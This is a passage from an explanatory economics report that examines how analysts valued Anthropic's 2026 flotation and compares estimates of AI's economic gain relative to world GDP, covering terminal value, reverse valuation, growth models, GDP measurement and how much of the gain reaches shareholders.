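The value varies about fivefold across Damodaran's own range for revenue. Even the smallest effect in the table matters when judging whether a price is too high. Anthropic closed its first day of trading at about $1.75 trillion, some $270 billion above Damodaran's estimate of its value. Raising growth after 2036 from 3% to 4.3% in the illustrative model adds the same amount. A common rule of thumb is that this growth rate should not exceed the yield on government bonds, which was about 5% at the time, so 4.3% would be acceptable. Someone who thinks the price was right can therefore defend it by slightly changing one assumption, which is an example of the joint-hypothesis problem.

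The terminal value also depends on how long the company can keep earning unusually high profits. Analysts call whatever protects such profits from competitors a moat. Khan (2026), in *Chasing New Frontiers* for the research firm Morningstar, gave Anthropic a "narrow" moat and was confident that its investments would earn more than its cost of capital over the next ten years. But in the illustrative model, those ten years contribute only $206 billion of the $1.52 trillion total. If competition then pushed returns down to the cost of capital, the business would be worth no more than the capital invested in it, and the total would fall to about $460 billion. An investor who accepts Khan's ten-year forecast could therefore still think the shares are priced at about three times their value.

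### When growth approaches the discount rate

The formula for terminal value multiplies next year's cash flow by 1/(r − g), where r is the discount rate and g is the growth rate. At a discount rate of 9%, this multiple is 16.7 if growth is 3%, 25 if it is 5%, 50 if it is 7%, and 100 if it is 8%. If growth is also 9%, the sum of the discounted cash flows has no finite value.

As a result, uncertainty about growth can raise a company's value. If g is equally likely to be 3% or 7%, the average multiple is 33.3, although the multiple at the average growth rate of 5% is only 25. The effect has no upper limit. A 1% chance that g is 8.99% adds 100 to the average multiple, which is six times the multiple for certain growth of 3%. An analyst who allows for very high growth can therefore end up with a value that depends almost entirely on a scenario they consider very unlikely.

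In *Growth Stocks and the Petersburg Paradox* (1957), the American finance professor David Durand connected this difficulty to a much older puzzle, the St Petersburg game. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $1 if that happens on the first toss, $2 on the second, $4 on the third, and so on. The chance of winning each prize halves as the prize doubles, so every possible toss adds 50 cents to the expected winnings. Because there is no limit to the number of tosses, the expected winnings are infinite. Yet hardly anyone would pay even $100 to play.

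Durand turned the game into a share. Imagine that a company pays a dividend of D in the first year and raises it by a fraction g every year after that. Before each payment someone tosses an unfair coin, which ends the game with probability r/(1 + r). The chance that the company is still paying in year t is then 1/(1 + r)ᵗ, the same factor by which an investor would discount year t's cash. The expected total is

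D/(1 + r) + D(1 + g)/(1 + r)² + D(1 + g)²/(1 + r)³ + … = D/(r − g)

which is the usual formula for the value of a growing company. If g is at least as large as r, the share has infinite expected value, like the original game. Durand noted that mathematicians had failed to agree on a solution to the paradox in over two hundred years, and he saw little hope of an agreed way to value growth stocks.

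One well-known answer to the paradox is that nobody can pay unlimited prizes. If the bank running the game has $1.1 trillion, the expected winnings are only $21. Similarly, no company can outgrow the economy forever, so analysts keep g at or below the economy's long-run growth rate. That cap is less useful for transformative AI, which might raise the economy's growth rate too.

### Why other analysts reached different values

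New Constructs published its report, "Anthropic Is The Most Ridiculous IPO of 2026", on 6 October, before Anthropic's accounts were public. Dina (2026), in *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’*, describes the report's calculations. The much-quoted valuation of $144 billion comes from the lowest of several scenarios, in which revenue grows by 20% a year from 2028 and profit after tax reaches $89 billion in 2035, at a margin of 20%. In the firm's middle scenario, revenue grows by 36% a year and the company is worth $1.1 trillion.

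The $89 billion figure implies revenue in the low scenario of about $100 billion in 2027 and $445 billion in 2035. If the middle scenario has the same starting point, its revenue reaches about $1.2 trillion in 2035. That is more than Damodaran expects in 2036, yet New Constructs arrives at a lower value than he does. Revenue growth can explain why New Constructs' own scenarios differ so much, but not why its valuation is lower than Damodaran's.

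In the low scenario, a yearly profit of $89 billion would be worth about $400 billion today at his discount rate, even with no growth after 2035. To arrive at $144 billion instead, New Constructs must assume much heavier investment along the way, a higher discount rate, or large debts that the company has to pay before its shareholders get anything. Heavier investment is the easiest of these to argue for, given the computing that Anthropic needs.

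PitchBook (2026), a data provider on private companies, found that an earlier valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 and a gross margin of 40% to 50%. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, before research and other overheads. If the gross margin fell below 35%, PitchBook's estimate of value would drop by 70% to 81%. The drop is steep because overheads take up much of the gross margin, so a modest rise in computing costs can eliminate most of the profit. PitchBook estimated that Anthropic's gross margin was about 44% in the second quarter, which supports the margin assumption, but accounts from 2026 cannot support the assumption about revenue in 2030.

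The bankers used a simpler method, according to Outlook Business, which expected them to value the company for its flotation at a multiple of its projected 2028 revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion. A valuation of $1.5 trillion is nearly 8 times that revenue. With a margin of 27.5% and a tax rate of 25%, the company would make about $40 billion of profit in 2028, and the price would be 37 times that. The method still depends on growth after 2028, because nobody would pay 37 times that year's profit without expecting a great deal of it. It looks less speculative than a forecast for 2036 only because it sets the terminal value eight years earlier.

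### Whether such forecasts carry any information

Ludovic Phalippou, a finance professor at Oxford, thinks these calculations are close to worthless. He values the company at under $1 billion, without a model. He accepts that forecasting cash flows may be reasonable for a mature electricity utility, but sees no point in discounting cash from 2045 when the company's main product did not exist in its current form a few years ago and the industry's leader can change within months. He also contrasts share valuation with private equity, where a buyer sets a business plan, a holding period and a target return, works out the most it can pay, and can later compare the results with the plan. A value that rests on profits after 2036 cannot be tested this way for a very long time.

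Anthropic's accounts give him some support. Armstrong reports that models released within the previous six months brought in more than 80% of revenue in the third quarter. At that rate, about twenty rounds of replacement would separate the models earning revenue in 2036 from those of 2026. Past growth is also a weak basis for a long-range forecast. Customers who were already paying a year earlier were paying about nine times as much by September 2026, but forecasters cannot extrapolate that growth rate for long.

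Taken literally, though, a valuation under $1 billion is also a forecast, and an extreme one. Anthropic held $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it would have to lose nearly all of that money and never earn it back. Its computing commitments make that possible, but anyone predicting it would need to give reasons.

Phalippou's case is more persuasive against precise valuations. The illustrative model is too rough to distinguish $1.5 trillion from $1.75 trillion, but it can rule out some valuations. With a margin of 27.5% and a discount rate near 10%, a company whose revenue will never exceed $200 billion cannot be worth $1.5 trillion. Someone who expects Anthropic to stay that small has a good reason not to buy its shares at the flotation price, even if they don't know the right price.

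### Working back from the price

In a reverse valuation, the analyst takes the price as given and calculates what the company would have to achieve to justify it. Phalippou calculates that at 25 times yearly earnings, a value of $1.4 trillion requires a sustainable profit of $56 billion a year, which means $280 billion of revenue at a net margin of 20%.

His calculation ignores how long investors must wait for the profit. Suppose the company reaches this level of profit only in ten years and pays its owners nothing before then. Investors who require 10% a year will need their $1.4 trillion to grow to $3.63 trillion by that time. At 25 times earnings, the profit must then be $145 billion, and revenue $726 billion. The multiple of 25 is also generous for a company that has stopped growing quickly. If investors require 10% and receive all the profit in cash, that multiple implies that profit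 will grow 6% a year forever.

Damodaran's version accounts for the delay. In his August 2026 slides, *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!*, he calculates break-even revenue for a price of $2 trillion, assuming a 30% after-tax margin and a 10% cost of capital. Anthropic would need close to $1.2 trillion in revenue if the AI market matures in ten years, and close to $2 trillion if it takes fifteen.

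A simple calculation comes close to both figures. At 10% a year, $2 trillion grows to $5.19 trillion in ten years. A 30% margin on revenue of $1.2 trillion gives a profit of $360 billion, so the company would then have to be worth 14.4 times its profit, close to the multiple that the terminal value formula gives for 3% growth. If the market takes fifteen years to mature, the company's value must reach $8.35 trillion, and the profit needed rises to $600 billion. Each year of delay raises the required profit by about 10%.

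New Constructs did the same exercise for the same $2 trillion valuation and found that Anthropic would need $3.6 trillion of revenue in 2035. That is about three times Damodaran's figure, and about 1.4 times the latest yearly revenue of Microsoft, Apple, Alphabet, Amazon, Nvidia, Meta and Oracle combined. The difference between the two revenue estimates comes entirely from the margin. New Constructs assumed a margin of only 10% after tax, which makes its required profit $358 billion, almost the same as Damodaran's $360 billion.

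Damodaran also applied the method to all AI product and service companies together. He assumed a combined price of $5 trillion, which he considered conservative, and a 20% margin. To justify that price, the companies would need $5 trillion of revenue in ten years or more than $8 trillion in fifteen. The ten-year figure is about twenty times what AI products were earning in November 2026.

One can also fix a growth path and solve for the investor's return. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) assumed that an investor buys at a $2 trillion valuation and that, after 2027, Anthropic's revenue grows as fast as Alphabet's did in its best ten years from a similar size. If the third quarter's slowdown continues and 2027 revenue is about $82 billion, the investor earns between 2.2% and 4.5% a year, less than on a government bond. If 2027 revenue is $193 billion, the investor earns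 between 11.4% and 13.9% a year. Anthropic's short history is compatible with either figure. Investors will know 2027 revenue by early 2028, so this version meets part of Phalippou's demand for a checkable forecast.

Reverse valuation therefore replaces an argument about price with one about profits, which people can compare with the size of markets and the record of other companies. It still needs a discount rate, a margin and a terminal multiple. It also assumes that the profits will go to shareholders, but Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company must balance investors' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects.

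Reverse valuation also doesn't show how likely the required profit is. The $360 billion a year, about twice what Nvidia earns, is an average over all possible outcomes, so the price could be justified even if sceptics are right that Anthropic will probably never earn that much. With the timing and discount rate unchanged, a one-in-ten chance of $3.6 trillion a year, and nothing otherwise, would justify the same $2 trillion.

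## Estimates of AI's economic value relative to world GDP

Every company valuation above relied on a forecast of the AI market's future size. Economists' estimates of the gain to the whole economy vary far more than the stock analysts' forecasts. In the best-known low estimate, AI adds less than 1% to output over ten years, while in some growth models output grows severalfold in the same period.

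Comparing the estimates requires a common baseline. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) projected in October 2025 that the world economy would produce $123.6 trillion in 2026, according to Voronoi's *The World's 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*. The IMF expects growth of 3.1% in 2026 and 3.2% in 2027, according to Our World in Data's *How fast is the global economy growing*. At the 2026 level, an AI that raised world output by 1% would add about $1.2 trillion a year. Gₜ in the earlier formula is this extra output, beyond what the world would have produced without the AI. It does not measure how much of that output reaches shareholders.

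### Counting tasks

The smallest estimates start from a list of the tasks people do at work. Suppose typing letters accounts for 1% of an economy's costs, and a new machine makes typing 30% cheaper. The economy can then produce the same output for 0.3% less, or roughly 0.3% more output for the same cost. That is a gain in total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. The calculation uses a version of Hulten's theorem, which is accurate for small changes.

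Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, applied the rule to AI in 2024. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, a collection of fourteen forecasts, gives most of his inputs. AI could affect about 20% of tasks in the United States, and companies would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, so AI would change 4.6% of all tasks. It would cut the labour cost of each by 27% on average. Since labour makes up only part of the cost of a task, Acemoglu also multiplied by a labour share of 0.57, according to *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025):

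0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.0071

Acemoglu first estimated a gain of 0.71% over ten years, which would come to about $0.9 trillion a year if it held worldwide. He then lowered the estimate to a little over half a percent because the early experiments had covered easy-to-learn tasks, and he expected AI to help less with work that depends heavily on context.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Acemoglu claims to cover all of AI's effects on the economy but leaves out the most important ones. The formula does omit faster research and products that nobody sells yet. It measures how much cheaper the work of 2024 could become, which is reasonable to measure but can't set an upper limit on the value of a technology that might invent things.

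The inputs are also dated. According to a revised version of *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), Acemoglu acknowledged in an October 2026 interview that AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, had arrived sooner than he had expected. He still thought companies were slow to use them.

### Larger inputs in the same formula

Later estimates mostly kept Acemoglu's method and changed his numbers. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities. By that test, 42% of jobs are exposed, and they account for about 40% of GDP. The paper keeps the assumption that automation would be profitable for 23% of exposed work, which leaves roughly a tenth of GDP. It puts the saving in labour costs at 25%, rising to 40% over several decades. A 25% saving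 on a tenth of GDP is 2.5% of GDP, but because adoption takes time, the projected gain is only 1.5% by 2035. It rises to 3.7% by 2075.

In 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel published a median estimate of 0.68 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, or about 7% over a decade, ten times Acemoglu's figure. As MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* points out, the two papers use the same formula and differ only in their inputs. Goldman Sachs also arrived at 7% in its 2023 forecast of the gain in world GDP. The bank thought generative AI could take over up to a quarter of current work, compared with Acemoglu's 4.6%.

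Economists at the OECD estimated in 2024 that AI would add between 0.25 and 0.6 percentage points to annual US productivity growth. They included savings that pass from one industry to another, such as when cheaper legal work lowers costs for banks. They then reduced the estimate to account for the Baumol effect, in which some industries become much more productive than others, spending shifts toward the slower ones, and the economy's average growth falls.

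Most of the disagreement is about how many tasks AI will affect. There is better evidence on savings per task, and it suggests that Acemoglu's figure of 27% of labour costs is not especially pessimistic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI usually raises productivity on a task by 20% to 60% in controlled studies and by 15% to 30% in real workplaces. A worker who produces 30% more per hour does the same job at 23% lower labour cost, a smaller saving than Acemoglu's. But an agent that finished the whole job alone would save nearly all of the labour cost, and experiments on people working with an AI assistant provide little evidence about that case.

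*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* tries to account for improvements in AI models. It extrapolates from experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers to an average productivity gain of 175% per task over the coming decade, and concludes that the economy's productivity would rise by 20%. That result requires AI to reach about 20% of all tasks, which is every task Acemoglu counted as exposed, including those he thought companies would not find worth automating. The calculation also treats a gain in output per hour as a cost saving, but no cost can fall by 175%. A worker who becomes 2.75 times as productive cuts the labour cost of a task by 64%, and using that figure gives a result of about 7%. The gain could be somewhat higher because people buy more of what becomes cheaper, but changes this large make Hulten's rule unreliable.

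These are also estimates of productivity, and GDP can rise further because companies invest more when returns are higher. In a Bank for International Settlements model, an extra 1.5 percentage points of productivity growth a year leaves GDP almost 30% higher after ten years, although the productivity gain alone is only 16%.

Little of this was visible in official statistics by late 2026. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI has had only a small effect on overall US productivity so far, and that the recent pickup in productivity probably has older causes. Most companies were using AI lightly or not at all, which is consistent with either a small eventual gain or a large one that has barely begun.

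### The wage bill

If AI could do every task at no cost, Acemoglu's formula would give 57%, which is labour's share. A cruder method that is popular in the AI industry is based on the same idea. It multiplies world GDP by the share that goes to workers and treats the result as the market for AI.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) puts labour's share of US income at 60%. Applied to the whole world, that share gives a wage bill of $74 trillion a year. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) uses a more cautious figure of about $50 trillion.

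SpaceX appears to have reasoned along these lines. Its IPO prospectus claimed a total addressable market of $28.5 trillion. Axios' *SpaceX's galaxy math* (2026) explains this as the most revenue the company could earn if it won every possible customer. The figure excludes Russia and China but is nearly as large as US GDP. AI accounts for $26.5 trillion of it, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026). Of that, $22.7 trillion is AI for businesses, according to Oman Observer's *SpaceX conquered the stars, now eyes bigger opportunity in AI*.

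The company made this estimate itself, in a document meant to sell its shares. The AI part is about a hundred times what all AI products and services were earning in November 2026. *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, a critical essay, notes that the world spends only $5 trillion to $6 trillion a year on information technology and software, and infers that the rest must be the wages of office workers AI would replace.

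The wages AI replaces don't measure the value it creates. Suppose a payroll clerk earns $50,000 a year, and an AI system can do the same work with $1,000 of computing. If only one company sells such a system, it might charge $49,000. Most of the clerk's wage then goes to that company, but no more payroll work gets done than before. If several companies sell equally good systems, competition will push the price close to $1,000. The clerk's employer then saves about $49,000, and the AI industry's revenue from the job is about 2% of the wage it replaced.

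In both cases, the gain to the world depends mainly on what the clerk does next. If the clerk finds other work worth $40,000, the world gains $39,000 after paying for the computing. If the clerk never works again, the world gains only the clerk's free time. Cheap payroll work might also attract new buyers, such as small firms that previously did without it, which would add to the total gain.

The wage bill is a poor guide to revenue and an uncertain one to the total gain. It isn't an upper limit either, since AI might do work that nobody could have done at any wage. In 2025 the investment firm PIMCO used the method more carefully, as a test. It calculated that the data-centre investment then under way could serve 4.9 billion monthly users, who at $20 a month would pay $1.2 trillion a year, or about 4% of US GDP. If labour savings were AI's only benefit, labour's share of US income would have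 to fall by four percentage points to cover that sum. It fell by five points between 2000 and 2010, when American manufacturing moved abroad. PIMCO concluded that investors must be counting on new products as well as cheaper labour.

SpaceX's figure looks much less plausible under the same test. If AI companies took $26.5 trillion a year out of wages, labour's share of world income would fall from 60% to about 39%, and it would fall even further in the countries that SpaceX counted.

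### Workers that companies can build

The estimates so far treat AI as a one-off improvement. Growth models project what happens afterwards, and some give far larger numbers because one assumption differs.

In an ordinary economy, investment runs into diminishing returns because companies can order more machines but not more people. A farm with one driver gains a lot from its first tractor and very little from its fifth. If AI could also do the driving, people could accumulate labour as they already accumulate factories. Suppose a machine worker costs $20,000 to build and earns $10,000 a year after running costs. An owner who reinvested all of the earnings would have 50% more machine workers every year, with no shortage of drivers to slow the growth.

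*GATE* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, builds this idea into a model of the same name. In the model, investment buys computing power and research into better chips and algorithms. More computing power lets AI do a larger share of tasks and run more digital workers on each one. Their output funds further investment. The model's growth rates are 2 to 20 times the usual 3% a year. According to Potlogea and Ho, who work with the model, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks. To reach 30% a year, a common threshold for "explosive growth", AI must automate about 50% to 70% of tasks.

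Potlogea and Ho do not take these dates and rates literally. GATE's default version predicted growth of 23% in 2027, which they called extremely unlikely, while the IMF projects 3.2% for that year. The model also put AI investment at $25 trillion in 2025 alone, which they contrast with commitments of $500 billion. These misses are stronger evidence against the timetable than against the mechanism, because the rapid growth depends on investment that nobody made. A possible reason for the shortfall is that GATE leaves out competing companies, wages and interest rates, and instead has an imaginary planner who invests for the good of everyone. A real company would invest less if it expected rivals or customers to get most of the benefit.

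Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled the same transition in 2024, ranking tasks by how much computing they need. AI takes over the least demanding tasks first, then harder ones as computing becomes cheaper. In their main scenario, AI can do every task within 20 years, and growth reaches about 18% a year. Wages fall by around 85% because nobody will pay a person much more than a machine costs for the same job.

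Other estimates focus on AI's effect on research. Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*, considers whether the world economy could grow by 20% to 30% a year, about ten times the present rate. The argument depends on a feedback loop in which more output supports more people, more people produce more ideas, and those ideas raise output again. The loop weakened when families in richer countries began to have fewer children. AI systems that do research could restore it, because their number would rise with output.

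Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu made a related argument in 2023 based on increasing returns to scale. Doubling the number of factories and workers should double output even if nobody learns anything new. If some of the extra workers do research, output more than doubles. Erdil, who also worked on GATE, has said he does not expect US growth to average 30% a year over the next ten years.

### The tasks that are hardest to automate

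The main reply to these models is that the tasks still done by humans would limit output. Suppose every product needs every task in fixed proportions, and AI does a fraction f of the tasks for free. The people who used to do those tasks move to the remaining ones, so each remaining task has 1/(1 − f) times as many workers as before, and output can rise by at most that factor.

| Share of tasks automated | Largest possible output, compared with before |
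|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times |
| 30% | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

An AI that did half of all work infinitely well would only double output. If AI took ten years to reach that point, annual growth would be about seven percentage points higher during those years, and then the extra growth would stop until AI could do more tasks.

Real proportions are not quite so fixed, because customers can use more of what is cheap and less of what is expensive. GATE's default setting allows for some of this substitution. Under that setting, the same calculation gives 2.5 times as much effective labour when AI does 30% of tasks and 5.8 times as much when it does half. Much of the disagreement is due to this substitution parameter, and economists have little evidence on its value for work that AI might do.

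*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises recent work by economists who expect bottlenecks to affect growth. Jones (2025) applies the argument to research. If AI designs drugs in an afternoon but trials still take years, the trials limit how quickly new drugs arrive. Jones and Tonetti (2026) allow AI to automate both production and research, and find that the tasks still done by slowly improving labour restrain growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* also describes a 2026 model in which growth accelerates without limit despite bottlenecks, provided that automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. Explosive growth therefore depends on the last and hardest tasks to automate.

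Potlogea and Ho reply that they tested bottlenecks and found them weaker than they had expected. With slower investment, uncertain investors and workers who cannot change jobs, GATE still gives 12% growth when AI has automated 40% of tasks. But a reader commenting on *On not feeling the AGI* points out that GATE has only one consumer product, made by combining all the tasks. It therefore cannot show what happens if AI makes software almost free while childcare costs as much as ever, and people want both. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), lists this simple treatment of demand among the model's limitations. The model also assumes that software can replace physical work without robots. But it leaves out AI's effect on general scientific progress, which would raise growth.

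In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas expect AI's abilities to keep improving very quickly, but consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4% to 5% is more reasonable, which would still be extraordinary by past standards. If rich countries would otherwise have grown by 2% a year, ten years at 4.5% would leave them 27% richer than without AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested growth of 10% to 15% a year.

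Korinek, Jones and their colleagues try to make the disagreement explicit by showing what each growth rate requires. In their modest scenario for the United States, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. Growth reaches 15% a year only in the extreme scenario, where AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, which has an interest in the subject, but the scenarios are conditional and do not imply that 15% growth is likely.

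Sytsma's RAND report, *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025), simulated many possible futures in two versions, one in which AI only assists people and one in which it can replace them completely. Replacement adds an average of 3.8 percentage points to yearly growth, with a median of 2.6. The average is higher because of a minority of simulations with very fast growth, and fundamental value depends on the average.

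### Russell's 13,500 trillion dollars

Probably the most quoted large number comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, imagines that general-purpose AI gives everyone on Earth the living standard of an American at the 88th percentile. World GDP would rise from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year, or about $94,000 for each of 8 billion people. He values the increase as a stream of income that lasts forever, discounted at 5%:

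($750 trillion − $76 trillion) / 0.05 = $13,480 trillion

The arithmetic is right, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, repeats the result. But the result's meaning depends on several assumptions.

Russell's higher estimate assumes that the full gain arrives at once. He also gives lower values of $9,400 trillion if the technology takes ten years to phase in and $6,800 trillion if it takes twenty. These are plausible because they fall between the values for two simple cases. If the gain rose in equal yearly steps, the values would be $10,900 trillion and $8,800 trillion, and if none of it arrived until the end of the period, they would be $8,300 trillion and $5,100 trillion.

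The calculation also assumes that the world economy would never grow without AI. Including ordinary growth can lower or raise Russell's figure, depending on how AI affects output. At 3% a year, a world economy of $76 trillion would reach $750 trillion without AI in about 77 years. If AI only makes the economy reach that level sooner, its benefit shrinks each year and then disappears. The present value is still about $11,600 trillion, because a 5% discount rate gives little weight to distant years. If AI instead keeps output ten times as high as it would otherwise have been, and the economy keeps growing at 3%, the gain grows too and is worth $33,700 trillion.

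The discount rate matters just as directly, since at 10% the figure halves.

Russell chose the tenfold rise as a goal and did not derive it from a model of what AI can do. Under the bottleneck formula, AI would have to do about 90% of all work to achieve it. Russell argues that this is possible because humanity already knows how to provide such a living standard and lacks only enough skilled labour to do it everywhere. He accepts that land and perhaps raw materials would become relatively more expensive. If one accepts the 5%, the figure is a fair estimate of what a tenfold richer world would be worth. It does not account for the probability of getting there, and none of that value is profit until somebody finds a way to charge for it.

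### The estimates side by side

The table converts each estimate into a yearly sum, using the IMF's figure of $123.6 trillion for world GDP. It applies estimates for one country to the whole world. The present value is twenty times the yearly sum, because it assumes a 5% discount rate and a sum that starts in a year and stays constant forever. For estimates of growth rates, the yearly sum is the extra output after ten years at that rate, compared with 3% growth, or with 2% for Moll and Imas.

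| Estimate | Gain as a share of GDP | Yearly flow, trillions | Present value, trillions | Multiple of world GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.71% | $0.9 | $18 | 0.14 |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model, by 2035 | 1.5% | $1.9 | $37 | 0.3 |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | 7% | $8.7 | $173 | 1.4 |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* | 20% | $25 | $494 | 4.0 |
| SpaceX's AI market (revenue) | 21% | $26.5 | $530 | 4.3 |
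| Moll and Imas, growth of 4.5% | 27% | $34 | $677 | 5.5 |
| RAND, 3.8 extra points of growth | 44% | $54 | $1,080 | 8.7 |
| World wage bill, at 60% of GDP | 60% | $74 | $1,480 | 12 |
| Korinek and Suh, growth of 18% | 289% | $358 | $7,150 | 58 |
| Russell | 545% | $674 | $13,480 | 109 |
| Explosive growth of 30% | 926% | $1,144 | $22,890 | 185 |

The largest present value is about 1,300 times the smallest. The table includes SpaceX's figure and the wage bill only because people often quote them as estimates of extra output, which they are not. Russell's row keeps his original dollar amounts. His gain is worth 177 years of world output at the $76 trillion a year he started from.

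The common treatment overstates the present value in every row by assuming that the gain starts immediately. A gain that starts ten years later is worth 39% less. The treatment also understates present value by assuming that the gain stays constant. If the gain grew by 3% a year along with the economy, its present value would be fifty times the first year's flow instead of twenty. Neither correction changes the ranking much. The single discount rate is a more serious simplification for the last few rows, because economies growing at 18% or 30% a year would be very unlikely to have the interest rates of 2026.

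The estimates differ mostly because those in the upper part of the table treat AI as a tool that makes existing work cheaper, while the growth models near the bottom assume that it can replace workers and then multiply. The gain of $10 trillion a year in the opening illustration looks modest by comparison. It is about 8% of world GDP, roughly what Goldman Sachs expected in 2023 from generative AI that would leave most work to people. An investor who sees a 20% chance of an economy like Korinek and Suh's is considering a gain more than thirty times larger.

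### What GDP misses when prices collapse

GDP adds up what people pay for things, so it is a rather poor measure of the value of goods that become nearly free. Suppose an economy spends $10 on legal advice, and then AI makes advice a hundred times cheaper and people use ten times as much of it. They now spend $1, so the legal industry has shrunk by 90% in money terms even though people get far more advice.

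Statisticians try to correct for this by holding prices constant, but the answer depends on which prices they use. At the old prices, the new advice is worth $100 and output has risen by 90%. At the new prices, the old advice was worth only 10 cents and output has risen by 1%. American statisticians use an average of the two methods, which gives 39% here. No fact about the legal advice or the haircuts determines which figure is right. The methods nearly agree when a price falls by a few percent, so the choice between them usually matters little, but transformative AI would cause price changes large enough to make them disagree widely.

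GDP omits some of AI's benefits. If a free chatbot answers a question for someone who would have paid $50 for the answer, GDP does not include that $50. If the person would otherwise have paid a professional, GDP may even fall. Diane Coyle, an economist at Cambridge, argues in Arab News' *A world of abundance?* that GDP is at best a lagging indicator of this sort of change. Steam power and electricity took decades to show up in the statistics, and even then the measured gains in income were surprisingly modest. She writes that it would be absurd to conclude that they were not transformative.

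Her point helps explain how someone can expect AI to change almost everything and still forecast growth of 4%. It is less useful for defending high share prices, because the $50 answer that nobody paid for is missing from the chatbot company's revenue as well as from GDP. If AI's benefits arrive mostly as falling prices, GDP will understate AI's value to its users but not its makers' earnings.

GDP can also overstate what is available to owners, because it counts investment as output. In GATE's default run, the planner invests about a quarter of world output in AI in the first year. Chips and data centres add to GDP when companies build them, but their depreciation is not subtracted as they wear out. An economy growing at 20% a year might use much of its new output to build more machines, which would leave owners little free cash flow until investment slowed.

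## How much of AI's value would reach shareholders

AI could add trillions of dollars to the world's yearly output without making its suppliers especially profitable. If the gain is $10 trillion a year and the owners of AI companies receive 2.2% of it, they get $220 billion a year, only a fifth more than Nvidia alone earned in its latest year. If they receive 20%, they get $2 trillion. The fraction they receive is the capture share, s in the earlier formula. Raising it from 2.2% to 20% would increase share values as much as raising the gain from $10 trillion to $91 trillion.

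### What innovators kept in the past

The figure of 2.2% comes from *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) by the Yale economist William Nordhaus. A company that finds a cheaper way to make something can keep the saving as profit or pass it to customers through lower prices. If innovators usually kept the saving, profits would rise noticeably when productivity grew quickly. Nordhaus looked for this effect in data on American nonfarm businesses from 1948 to 2001, and estimated that innovators at first keep about 7% of the gain. He judged that their share then shrinks by about 20% a year as rivals catch up.

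Suppose an innovation is worth $100 a year forever. The innovator keeps $7 in the first year, and imitation reduces that amount by 20% each year. At a discount rate of 9%, which reproduces Nordhaus's result, the innovation has a present value of $1,111 and the innovator's share is worth $24, or 2.2%. With the same speed of imitation, an innovator would have to start with 64% of the gain to end up with 20% of its present value.

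Nordhaus counted only profits above the normal return on capital. Investors in a data centre also receive a normal return, but this only compensates them for the money they put in. His figure is an average across all kinds of innovations, many of them easy to copy, and some companies did far better. His data end before Google and Facebook became dominant.

AI developers could do worse than the average innovator. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that a lead on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, loses half its value in six to twelve months. If an innovator's share started at 7% and halved every year, its owners would receive only 1.1% of the total value. But developers also have advantages that most innovators lacked. They can keep a model on their own servers and sell only its output, so rivals can't buy it and take it apart as they could a new machine. Very few companies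 can afford to train a competing model.

### How easily customers can leave

Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, doubts that AI developers can keep their customers. In a November 2026 conversation reproduced in *bubbel trubbel* (Krugman, 2026), he contrasts AI with search, where Google could end up with 90% of the market. He says Claude, ChatGPT and Grok all work well enough for most people, and that Claude will even suggest ChatGPT to a user who complains about high bills and explain how to switch. He also thinks most users don't much need the newest model, just as most drivers would have little use for a car that goes 1,000 miles an hour.

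Phalippou's claim that rival models are close substitutes is supported by user rankings. He reports that in March 2026 the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of one another on Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. On the usual scale for such ratings, users prefer a model with a 22-point lead about 53% of the time.

Furman's claim about older models fits the evidence less well, because Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old. Furman is also cautious about his own conclusion. He called Tesla's shares a bubble in April 2017, and they have since risen by about 2,000%.

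Businesses have noticed how much they are spending on AI. An AI consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026). The same article cites Ramp data showing that Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business customers in April. Such a quick change in the lead suggests that customers will switch to a better product, which helps the company with the best model this year but makes profits in 2036 harder to predict.

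### Prices and margins

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what developers can charge. Any company with suitable chips can offer such a model, so competition keeps its price near the cost of computing. If an open-weight model does a job for $1, and a developer's own model saves the customer another $3 in mistakes, the developer can charge at most $4, so its profit depends on its model remaining better than the open-weight ones.

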